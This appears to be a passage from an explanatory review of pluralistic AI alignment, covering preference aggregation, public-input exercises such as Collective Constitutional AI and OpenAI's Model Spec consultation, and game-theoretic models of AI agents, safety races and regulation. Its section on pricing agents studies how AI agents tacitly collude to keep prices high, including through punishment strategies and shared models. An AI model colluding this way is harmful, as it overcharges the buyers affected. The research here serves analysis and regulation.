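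A developer may not know which groups exist. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where raters seem to disagree. Half the ratings in their dataset rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25 per cent of the prompts in a set designed to trick chatbots. When the researchers used the low end of the predicted range instead, the figure fell to 13 per cent, and the model became only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. Since these tests in 2023, researchers have called for developers to record preferences by group or by person instead of pooling them.

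### Working out the effect on each person

Once a developer has each person's preferences, somebody still has to decide how to combine them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start with how a system's decisions affect each person and work back to the model. They assume that preferences are linear, so an option's value to a person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight that person gives it. The system repeatedly chooses between two options, and a person's welfare is how much better off they are than if it had chosen by coin flip.

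Suppose the housing office often has to choose between a household that has waited longer and one in greater need. In half of these cases, the first household has waited two years longer and scores one point lower on need. In the other half, it has waited one year longer and scores two points lower. Ana gives each year of waiting a weight of 1 and each point of need a weight of 3, so she favours the needier household in every case. Ben gives each year a weight of 3 and each point a weight of 1, so he always favours the household that has waited longer.

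Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise a system by its impact,

ψ = E[α(π − ½)],

where α is the difference in features between the two options, π is the probability that the system chooses the first one, and E is the average over all cases. If the office always chooses the longer wait, the impact is 0.75 years of waiting and −0.75 points of need. To find Ben's welfare, multiply each part by his weight and add the results, which gives 3 × 0.75 − 1 × 0.75 = 1.5.

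| What the system does | Impact (years, need) | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the longer wait | 0.75, −0.75 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always chooses the greater need | −0.75, 0.75 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Chooses the longer wait in the first kind of case and the greater need in the second | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows Ana or Ben at random | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mixing two policies gives an impact between theirs, so the possible impacts form a convex set, a shape with no dents or holes. Here it is a parallelogram, with the first three policies in the table at three of its corners. Welfare depends on a model's internal weights in a complicated way, but it is a weighted sum of the parts of the impact, so finding the impact with the highest average welfare is a standard problem in linear optimisation. Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that the designer can work backwards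 from any impact inside the set to a model that produces it. Impacts on the edge are harder to reach, because a model's internal weights may have to grow without limit to get close to them.

The method makes it easy to limit harm. Suppose nine residents share Ben's preferences and one shares Ana's. Always choosing the longer wait gives the highest average welfare, 1.2, but leaves Ana at −1.5. The office could require that nobody do worse than they would if a coin toss decided each case. The best policy would then choose the longer wait in every case of the first kind, but in only 40 per cent of cases of the second kind. Ana's welfare rises to 0, that of the other nine falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the average falls to 1.08. Raising Ana's weight in the average from 0.10 to 0.18, with everyone else's unchanged, gives the same result. A designer can also set minimums for groups, or cap each person's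 loss at a given share of their best possible result.

Even with a floor, people can gain by lying about their preferences. If Ana claimed to give need a weight of 10 instead of 3, the system would choose the compromise in the third row of the table, and her true welfare would rise from 0 to 1. Settling each kind of case by a suitable vote removes this incentive. So does following one person chosen at random, because what Ana reports then matters only when the system follows her. But in the table, following Ana or Ben at random gives both of them 0 when they could each have had 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the distortion of this method has no upper limit.

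They also proved that ordinary RLHF has the same average impact as picking a random rater for each question and copying that rater's choice, provided the questions in training match those in use. If raters never make mistakes, honesty is then their best policy. Residents in the earlier example gained by falsely ranking C above B because the developer used the scores differently. The office used only the top answer, so the lie did them no harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model chooses between two options with the probabilities it has learned, so the same lie would give those residents C more often.

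### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolley problems

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the method on four sets of choices that real people had made: which of two patients should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, which of two chatbot responses was better, and which of two groups an automated vehicle should spare. They estimated each person's weights from their choices and then calculated how everyone would fare under different methods.

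| Choices | Average welfare lost by following a random person | New choices that the linear model predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The losses were large but far from the worst case, and they were smallest where majorities were clearest. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features counted in an option's favour but disagreed about how much each one should count.

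Wojtowicz and colleagues studied 2,387 participants' preferences over chatbot responses. RLHF, following a randomly chosen person, and even the policy with the highest average welfare each left some participants worse off than a coin flip would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare prevented this by design, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate.

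All of these results depend on the estimated weights. On the trolley problems, the linear model predicted new choices only slightly better than chance, so a floor might protect preferences that people don't really have. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested a more flexible model that adds the square of each feature. It predicted clearly better only for kidneys, and even there, using the linear model reduced welfare by only about 1 per cent. This gives some reassurance about assuming linearity, but not about features missing from both models. The researchers described chatbot responses with only 15 features and don't claim that this is enough. They also calculated welfare from the same estimates and did not ask people whether a decision had left them better off.

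### Who chooses the rule?

Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue in a position paper that social choice theory should guide AI alignment when people's feedback differs. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites it among several papers that recommend this approach. The main argument for the approach is that developers are combining preferences anyway. With social choice theory, the housing office can work out that its method will pick B over the majority's first choice, and that dropping C would reverse the result. Without it, the office might take B's higher score as a fact about what residents want.

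Baum and Slavkovik (2025) object that aggregation only moves moral choices elsewhere, a difficulty that fair processes share. The housing office must still choose who rates the answers, which answers they see, whether a strong preference should count for more than a weak one, and how much harm to one person is acceptable for the sake of the rest. No theorem settles these choices; Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that some requirements can't all be met, but not which one a town should give up.

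Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that their method gives power to whoever sets the weights and floors, and they leave open who that should be. They reply that RLHF already sets weights through its choice of raters, usually without anyone noticing. Residents can at least read and dispute a written rule that nobody may do worse than they would with a coin flip, but they can change it only if the housing office has to listen to them.

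## What has asking the public shown?

Since 2023, developers and researchers have asked thousands of people how AI systems should behave. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers, and OpenAI used them to revise the rules for its models. Other researchers have looked for better questions or studied how much the result depends on who answers.

### A constitution written by the public

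In Constitutional AI, a written constitution like Claude's replaces some human ratings. A model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The developer then trains on these choices, much as in RLHF.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let members of the public write the constitution. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants added more than 1,000 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

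Polis sorted participants into two groups of people who tended to vote alike. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, and a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 and be left out, even though about three quarters of all participants agreed with it.

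*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form their own group. If 5 per cent of each group were disabled, and all of them rejected a statement that everybody else accepted, the statement would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily be included.

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often promoted good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Most statements weren't divisive, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of common ground. But people can easily agree on something vague. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* criticises a principle that told the model to choose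 the response with "the most good qualities". Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two models were almost equally good at language and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

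On a political opinion survey, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans of every political leaning, even though its principles came from a cross-section of Americans. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. It probably did so because the people who contributed the principles had asked for impartiality. People can want an AI system to give different answers from their own, so a developer who wants to respect the public has to decide whether the system should answer as people want it to or as they would themselves.

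Human raters found no significant difference between the models in helpfulness and a barely significant one in harmlessness. The paper labels the second score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better on harmlessness.

These tests show that changing the constitution changed the model, but they don't show that the model followed the public's principles, because none of them measured how closely it followed each one. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate this for any such model. With only one model per constitution, it is also hard to tell whether the lower bias came from the public's values or from an accident of wording.

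The sample was less representative than its size suggests. The researchers excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. But AI systems can still affect people who know nothing about AI, for example by rejecting their applications to rent a flat. The researchers also limited what the public could ask for to what they considered feasible. They removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of reporting anything. An AI agent with access to email can now do so, so the public's view on this would be useful.

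### Asking about values instead of rules

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to avoid vague principles by asking 500 Americans about particular cases. The participants were chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. OpenAI supported the work. Each participant considered one of three requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl thinking about an abortion asked what she should do.

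GPT-4, an OpenAI model, interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when it replied. It condensed the answers into a "values card", a short list that the participant could edit. One participant wanted the chatbot to help the girl find more experienced people in her life, while another wanted it to encourage her to make her own choice. The interviews were meant to uncover the values behind slogans, and 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

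GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from other values that score well. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C gets some credit for both judgements. The researchers hoped this would bring out expertise without anyone having to name the experts. In the abortion case, the value most common among women who had considered an abortion themselves rose to the top as more people took part, but it slipped slightly when the researchers just counted votes. This is encouraging, though it is only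 one value in one case.

About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and about the same share thought their own value ended up in a fair position. The process scored higher on every question about legitimacy than a Polis vote that the researchers ran for comparison.

The agreement about wisdom is weaker evidence because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding partly to good storytelling. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. A stronger test would give other participants an equally persuasive story of the reverse change. The researchers also did not train a model on the graph, so people approved of a process without seeing how a chatbot would behave as a result.

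### Different people prefer different models

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, to judge models directly. They designed the United States and British samples to match each country's census. Each participant described their values and then held up to six conversations with chatbots, some about their values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. The participants tried a total of 21 models in late 2023.

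The models' ranking varied with the participants and the topic. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation may be chance, because even random samples of 100 people ranked the leading models quite differently. Style mattered too, since people rated refusals lower and longer answers higher. But people still disagreed when they had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

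Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the US sample, let each group pick its favourite model and checked how the whole sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 men tended to make worse choices for everybody else than representative groups did. Groups of 100 white people made slightly better choices for the population on average than representative groups of the same size, but non-white people were worse off.

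No single default model would have been most people's first choice. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or so they saw, though this was well above the 25 per cent expected by chance. The 21 models are now obsolete, so their rankings no longer matter, but someone still has to decide whose preferences should count in newer models.

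### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's document describing how its models should behave. In February, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that OpenAI had been running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. In August, *Collective alignment* (2025) described how public input had led to changes in the document.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, but did not read the Model Spec itself. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses. Three of the four responses to each prompt were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions. Participants had concrete cases to judge, but unlike Polis users, they could not raise subjects that the company had left out.

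OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent is not a direct measure of public support for the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that it had already trained the model on data about human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the document. The model might therefore have agreed with people even if the document had said something else. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the responses without the document, or with a deliberately different one.

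Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. Changes to the most fundamental rules were the least likely to be adopted. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

So the public only advised OpenAI, which made the decisions. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback of this kind as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI. But advice that a company is free to reject gives the public little control. Anthropic's experiment was no more binding, since Huang and colleagues describe no commitment to use the public constitution in a product.

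OpenAI argues in its defence that people who judge one response at a time don't have to consider its wider effects. A participant might reasonably want a chatbot to write a persuasive political message, while the company has to consider what happens if the chatbot writes millions of them. A thousand readers of English also have little authority to decide for everyone else the models affect. These are good reasons not to adopt every result automatically, but weaker reasons for leaving the final decision to the company alone, because it has a commercial interest in the answer and its reviewers represent the public even less than the participants do.

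*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how the United States used public consultation to revise its system for allocating donated kidneys. Repeated rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and other people affected led to a new formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years, whereas AI developers now release new models every few months.

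### Statements that a divided group can endorse

AI might also make public deliberation faster. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It is meant to help people agree on any subject, whereas the exercises described above aimed to decide how AI should behave.

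About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The participants then rank a few of the drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the winners of the two rounds.

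In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues compared the system's first statements with those of human mediators in 75 groups. Participants preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional mediator. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

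The round of criticism seems to have helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time. They may have preferred it because they had put more work into it, so the researchers also produced some revisions without showing the system the criticisms. Groups ranked these lower than revisions based on the criticisms.

Groups were also less divided after using the system, but not after members only read one another's opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured this by the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points and is less divided than a group split three to two, which scores 20. They found the same pattern in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of UK residents, and concluded that bias in the system did not explain the shifts in opinion.

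Less division is not always an improvement. People may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument, or because they were reluctant to disagree with a statement presented as the group's view. Support for the majority's position did grow, but *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers alone would justify.

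The same essay warns that the model predicting people's rankings may be less accurate for those who don't write in standard English. The system would then serve them worse, and they would have trouble finding out why. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate, but participants in these experiments wrote to a machine and never had to face one another. A landlord in the town could approve a carefully worded statement about deposits without meeting a tenant who can't afford a deposit.

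SCAI similarly suggests that AI could help with stalled public decisions but warns against using technology to replace politics. A town could use the Habermas Machine to draft a housing rule that landlords and tenants both accept. But the system works only with the opinions it receives, so newcomers still looking for a flat would have no influence on the draft unless somebody invited them to take part.

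## What does game theory predict?

A town that has agreed on a housing rule still has to predict what will happen when landlords' and tenants' agents adapt to the rule and to one another. One way is to model the situation as a game. The modeller specifies the players, the actions open to each, what each knows when it acts, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. The modeller then solves for an equilibrium, usually a Nash equilibrium, and changes the assumptions one at a time to see which ones the prediction depends on.

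In the game between Ana's and Ben's agents, holding several flats gained a tenant $100 and cost the other $200. If the town charged $150 for extra holds, holding several would leave either tenant $50 worse off than holding one, whatever the other did, so both agents would hold one. If the landlords were players too, the model would have to include what they lose when rents fall. If the same agents met every month, each could base its next move on the other's last one, which creates equilibria that don't exist when they meet only once.

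### Rival shops that set prices every week

Suppose the town requires a smoke alarm in every flat, and *n* shops sell the same alarm, which costs them $20. Each shop has an AI agent that sets its price once a week. Landlords buy 1,000 alarms a week at any price up to $30. They buy from the cheapest shop, or split their purchases equally if several shops tie for the lowest price. If the shops competed only once, their agents would undercut one another until the price was about $20 and no shop made a profit.

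In a repeated game the agents can keep the price at $30 without ever communicating. Suppose each charges $30 as long as all the others do, and $20 forever after any of them charges less. Let π be the shops' total weekly profit at $30, which is $10,000, and let δ be the weight a shop puts on next week's profit, so that $1 next week is worth δ dollars now. An agent that sticks to $30 earns its shop

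(π/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [*n*(1 − δ)].

An agent that charges $29.99 takes almost all of π for one week and gets nothing afterwards. Sticking to $30 is at least as good if π / [*n*(1 − δ)] ≥ π, which gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The weight has to be at least 0.5 for two shops, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Collusion is harder in a larger group because each shop has a smaller share to lose and more customers to steal. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives this threshold and shows how it changes with market conditions.

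| Change to the model with two shops | Weight needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prices stay fixed for *T* weeks at a time | (1/2)^(1/*T*) | 0.84 if *T* is 4 |
| In any later week, a newcomer may sell at cost, with probability μ | 1/(2 − μ) | 0.67 if μ is 0.5 |
| Price cuts are secret, and demand vanishes in any week with probability μ | 1/[2(1 − μ)] | 0.63 if μ is 0.2 |
| Demand grows at rate *g* | 1/[2(1 + *g*)] | 0.45 if *g* is 0.1 |
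| Demand is randomly a fraction ε above or below average | (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) | 0.60 if ε is 0.5 |

The third row describes a monitoring problem. A shop that sells nothing can't tell whether demand has vanished or a rival has secretly cut its price. If the agents never punish a bad week, they can cheat without consequence, but if they always punish one, they will sometimes start a price war when nobody has cheated. If demand vanishes in at least half of all weeks, no weight below 1 is enough to keep the price at $30.

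AI agents affect several of these conditions. They can change prices within minutes, so a shop that cuts its price gains less before the others respond. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the formula implies that up to 21 shops can collude if they change prices once a year, and more than 7,000 if they change them daily. The second figure shows that impatience hardly ever prevents collusion among fast sellers, though it isn't a forecast of how many would collude. If fast sellers do compete, the reason must be something else, such as newcomers, secret discounts or failure to settle on a price.

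Agents can also check rivals' public prices constantly, which removes much of the doubt about who has cheated. Agents that run on the same model may settle on the same high price, and respond to a price cut in the same way, without exchanging a message. Ivaldi and colleagues expect larger groups to have more trouble finding a price that everybody treats as the obvious one, but this would be easier for similar agents.

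### Do learning algorithms find these strategies?

The derivation shows that no shop would gain by leaving a collusive arrangement, but it doesn't show how the agents would get into one. Economists study this by simulating pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulates two firms that use Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm keeps a running estimate of what each price earns and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. In earlier simulations, the algorithms changed prices simultaneously or in turn. Conjeaud and colleagues had them change prices at random times, and varied the probability that both changed together.

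Algorithms that ignored the rival's price, or used only its average since their own last change, colluded only when updates were well synchronised. Algorithms that had access to the rival's current price colluded even when their timing was independent. Monitoring therefore seems to matter more than acting at the same moment. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that regulators could weaken collusion by adding random delays to price changes. They also criticise a law in Western Australia that has made petrol stations change prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001. Most academic studies associate the law with higher prices. Competition increased in Germany, which published petrol prices without synchronising them. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

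Even in a simple market, learning doesn't reliably lead to equilibrium. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a more advanced type of algorithm and found that it could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36 per cent of simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, at least one firm could have gained from such a cut.

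Prices can also stay high without the threat of punishment. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) shows that two short-sighted firms that choose and update their pricing models independently can both end up charging collusive prices. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), algorithms that learn only from the prices they actually charge can keep prices close to the monopoly level, while those that also work out what other prices would have earned tend to compete. A regulator who looks only for punishments would miss this kind of collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) suggests that, for the same reason, banning algorithms that make threats may not guarantee competition.

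The earlier finding about German petrol stations came mainly from places with local competition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations competed and both adopted pricing software, but prices did not change at stations without a local rival. This suggests that interaction between the algorithms raised the margins, since software that was simply better at pricing should have helped the stations without rivals too. But the same paper reports that no comprehensive theory yet predicts when algorithms will collude, cycle or behave chaotically.

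### A listing service that everyone searches

In the pricing game, the shops gain from cooperation at their customers' expense, but when agents share a resource, cooperation can benefit everyone who uses it. Suppose ten tenants' agents search the town's free listing service. The more they search, the slower the service gets, so more of the flats they find are already taken. Each search is worth 220 cents minus one cent for every search that any of them makes that day.

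If each agent makes 11 searches, the total is 110 and each search is worth 110 cents. Each tenant gains 1,210 cents, or $12.10 a day, which is the most that all ten can gain at once. If Ana's agent then makes a twelfth search, it is worth 109 cents to her, but her other 11 searches each lose a cent, so she gains 98 cents. The other nine tenants lose a cent on each of their 99 searches, so together they lose 99 cents, one more than Ana gains.

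Ana's agent serves her well by searching more, and every other agent faces the same choice. The agents stop adding searches only when each makes 20, which is a Nash equilibrium. The other nine agents then make 180 searches in total, so if Ana's agent makes *x* searches, she gets *x*(40 − *x*) cents, which is highest when *x* is 20. Each tenant gets 20 × 20 = 400 cents, or $4 a day, a third of what they could have had.

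The waste grows with the number of agents. If *n* agents share the service, their total at equilibrium is 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the greatest possible total, which is 89 per cent with two agents, 33 per cent with ten and 4 per cent with a hundred. A test with a handful of agents could therefore make the problem look minor. Trivedi and colleagues warn that greater capability can make such problems worse, because a more capable agent is quicker to exploit whatever is left.

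Repetition can help here just as it helps the shops. Suppose all ten agents make 11 searches a day as long as everyone else does, and 20 forever after anyone makes more. An agent that breaks the arrangement does best to make 60 searches, which earns its tenant 3,660 cents for one day and 400 a day from then on. Restraint pays if the weight on tomorrow is at least

(3,660 − 1,210) / (3,660 − 400) ≈ 0.75.

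This requires the agents to notice when someone searches too much. The same visibility that helps shops overcharge landlords would help tenants protect the listing service, so whether it is good to make agents' behaviour more visible to one another depends on who the arrangement leaves out.

### Developers who can skip safety work

Some models follow whole populations instead of a few calculating players. Successful strategies spread because others copy them, so nobody has to work out an equilibrium. If a share *x* of developers does safety work and earns *f*_S on average, while the rest skip it and earn *f*_U, the replicator equation gives the rate at which the share changes:

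d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*_S − *f*_U).

Safety work spreads when it has a higher payoff than skipping it. The change is slow when nearly everyone does safety work or nearly everyone skips it, because the rate of change includes the factor *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share doing safety work.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers to dominate some area of AI. A safe developer needs *W* rounds of work to finish, and an unsafe one works *s* times as fast. The winner gets a prize *B*, and each round also brings a smaller benefit *b*, which the developers share. Safety work costs *c* per round. A developer that always skips it has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains, and may also be found out in any round and lose that round's benefit. In the main example of a short race, *B* is 10,000, *W* is 100, *b* is 4, *c* is 1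 and *s* is 1.5.

In a short race, the prize outweighs the other gains and costs, so a simplified model can leave them out. The table shows what a developer earns against one rival, where 1 is what each of two safe developers earns per round when they share the prize.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

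When an unsafe developer competes with a safe one, the unsafe developer wins the whole prize, worth 2, and gets it *s* times as fast, but keeps it only if there is no disaster. If *p* is the probability of disaster, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when *s*(1 − *p*) > 1, or equivalently when *p* < 1 − 1/*s*. If *s* is 1.5, *p* must be below about 33 per cent.

At a risk of 60 per cent, two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.6. But an unsafe developer earns 1.2 against a safe one, and a developer does better by skipping safety work whatever its rival does, so the share of safe developers falls to zero under the replicator equation. At a risk of 70 per cent, safety work spreads only if more than about 82 per cent of developers already do it. At a risk of 90 per cent, that threshold falls to about 18 per cent.

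Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers instead of using the replicator equation. Developers usually copy more successful ones but sometimes make mistakes or try something new, so the population can move between mostly safe and mostly unsafe. It is mostly safe most of the time if safety work can spread even when fewer than half of developers do it. This happens when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), or above 78 per cent in this example.

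Regulation that enforces safety work helps in a short race when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, because developers skip the work even though they would all earn more if nobody skipped it. Above 78 per cent, they mostly do the work without regulation. Below 33 per cent, regulation lowers their average payoff by slowing them down. With more than two developers in each race, regulation helps over a wider range of risks, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the rest.

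If the prize is a million rounds away, income along the way matters more than in a short race, and developers caught taking risks lose much of it. Developers may therefore do safety work even when they would earn more on average by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in such a long race, for example by monitoring less.

This conclusion depends heavily on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They also consider disasters that harm all the racers, but the public is not a player, so its losses are left out. Suppose each disaster also caused outsiders a loss ten times what a safe developer earns. In the simplified short race, two unsafe developers would then be better for society only if 1.5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* were more than 1, which requires a risk below about 4 per cent instead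 of 33. The model is therefore a weak argument for letting developers skip safety work, although it explains well why they may do so.

### Users and regulators as players

A model that simply assumes a penalty for unsafe work also assumes that somebody will enforce it. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, make regulators players with costs of their own. In their basic model, *x* is the share of users who trust and adopt AI, *y* the share of developers who make it safe, and *z* the share of regulators who enforce the rules. The shares change according to

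d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) *b* [*y* + ε(1 − *y*)],

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(*uxz* − *c*),

d*z*/d*t* = *z*(1 − *z*)[−*k* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*].

Here *b* is what a user gains from safe AI, and ε is the fraction of that gain that unsafe AI provides, which is negative if unsafe AI does harm. A developer pays *c* for safety work, or a penalty *u* if caught without it. Enforcement costs a regulator *k*, plus *v* for each punishment. The bracket in the last equation is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing the rules, however severe the penalty. Developers then stop doing safety work. Users keep adopting AI if even unsafe AI benefits them, and abandon it otherwise.

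One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. In one example, the reward exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5, enforcement costs 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 and safety work costs 0.5. If all users adopt AI, regulators gain from enforcing the rules while fewer than two thirds of developers are safe, and developers gain from safety work while more than a third of regulators enforce. The result can be a cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators stop enforcing because there are too few unsafe developers to catch, and developers then stop doing safety work.

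The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good record. Regulators in the model receive funding of 4 when people adopt AI, so a regulator that stops enforcing the rules loses that funding. This can keep both regulators and developers honest if enforcement costs 0.5, but not if it costs 5, more than the funding. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend public investment in the ability to test AI systems, and clear information about which regulators do their job.

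Checking takes effort, and users may stop doing it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as a decision to check less often. Suppose a developer earns 4 for each of ten rounds in which a user adopts its product, and safety work costs 1 a round. If the user checks every round and leaves after one bad experience, an unsafe developer earns 4 once, or an average of 0.4 a round, while a safe one earns 3 a round. Checking is therefore enough to keep the developer safe. But once all developers are safe, users who don't check save effort and lose nothing, so users stop checking. An unsafe developer then earns 4 a round, more than the 3 a safe one earns.

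A penalty larger than the cost of safety work closes this gap. Bashir and colleagues find that safe, widely used AI emerges when developers face such a penalty and users can still manage to check occasionally. Otherwise, people adopt unsafe AI or reject AI altogether. The model assumes that regulators impose the penalty, but Alalawi and colleagues show that they can fail to do so. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and other commentators who can investigate developers, and *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses language models to play users, developers and regulators.

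### Copies, readable code and commitments

Game theorists usually assume that each player chooses separately. This is doubtful if Ana's and Ben's agents are copies of one model with similar instructions. If the agents always make the same choice, Ana and Ben get 400 each when both agents hold one flat and 300 each when both hold several, so holding one is better. If Ben's agent instead matches Ana's with probability *q*, holding one flat gives Ana 400*q* + 200(1 − *q*) on average, and holding several gives her 300*q* + 500(1 − *q*). Holding one is better for her if *q* is above 0.75.

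Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. Some think Ana's agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Others think it should hold several flats, because its choice can't affect the copy's and Ana gets $100 more whatever the copy does. An agent's behaviour would depend on which view it learned in training. Copies that cooperate because of the first view could also keep the price of smoke alarms at $30 without any threat of a price war. And copies do badly at tasks that require them to act differently from one another, such as Riedl's guessing game.

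Programs can also cooperate by reading one another's code. Suppose Ana and Ben each submit a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other before it acts. Ana submits one that holds one flat if the other program is identical to itself, and several flats otherwise. If Ben submits the same program, both get 400. If he submits anything else, he gets at most 300. Neither can gain by changing programs, so they cooperate even though they meet only once. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004.

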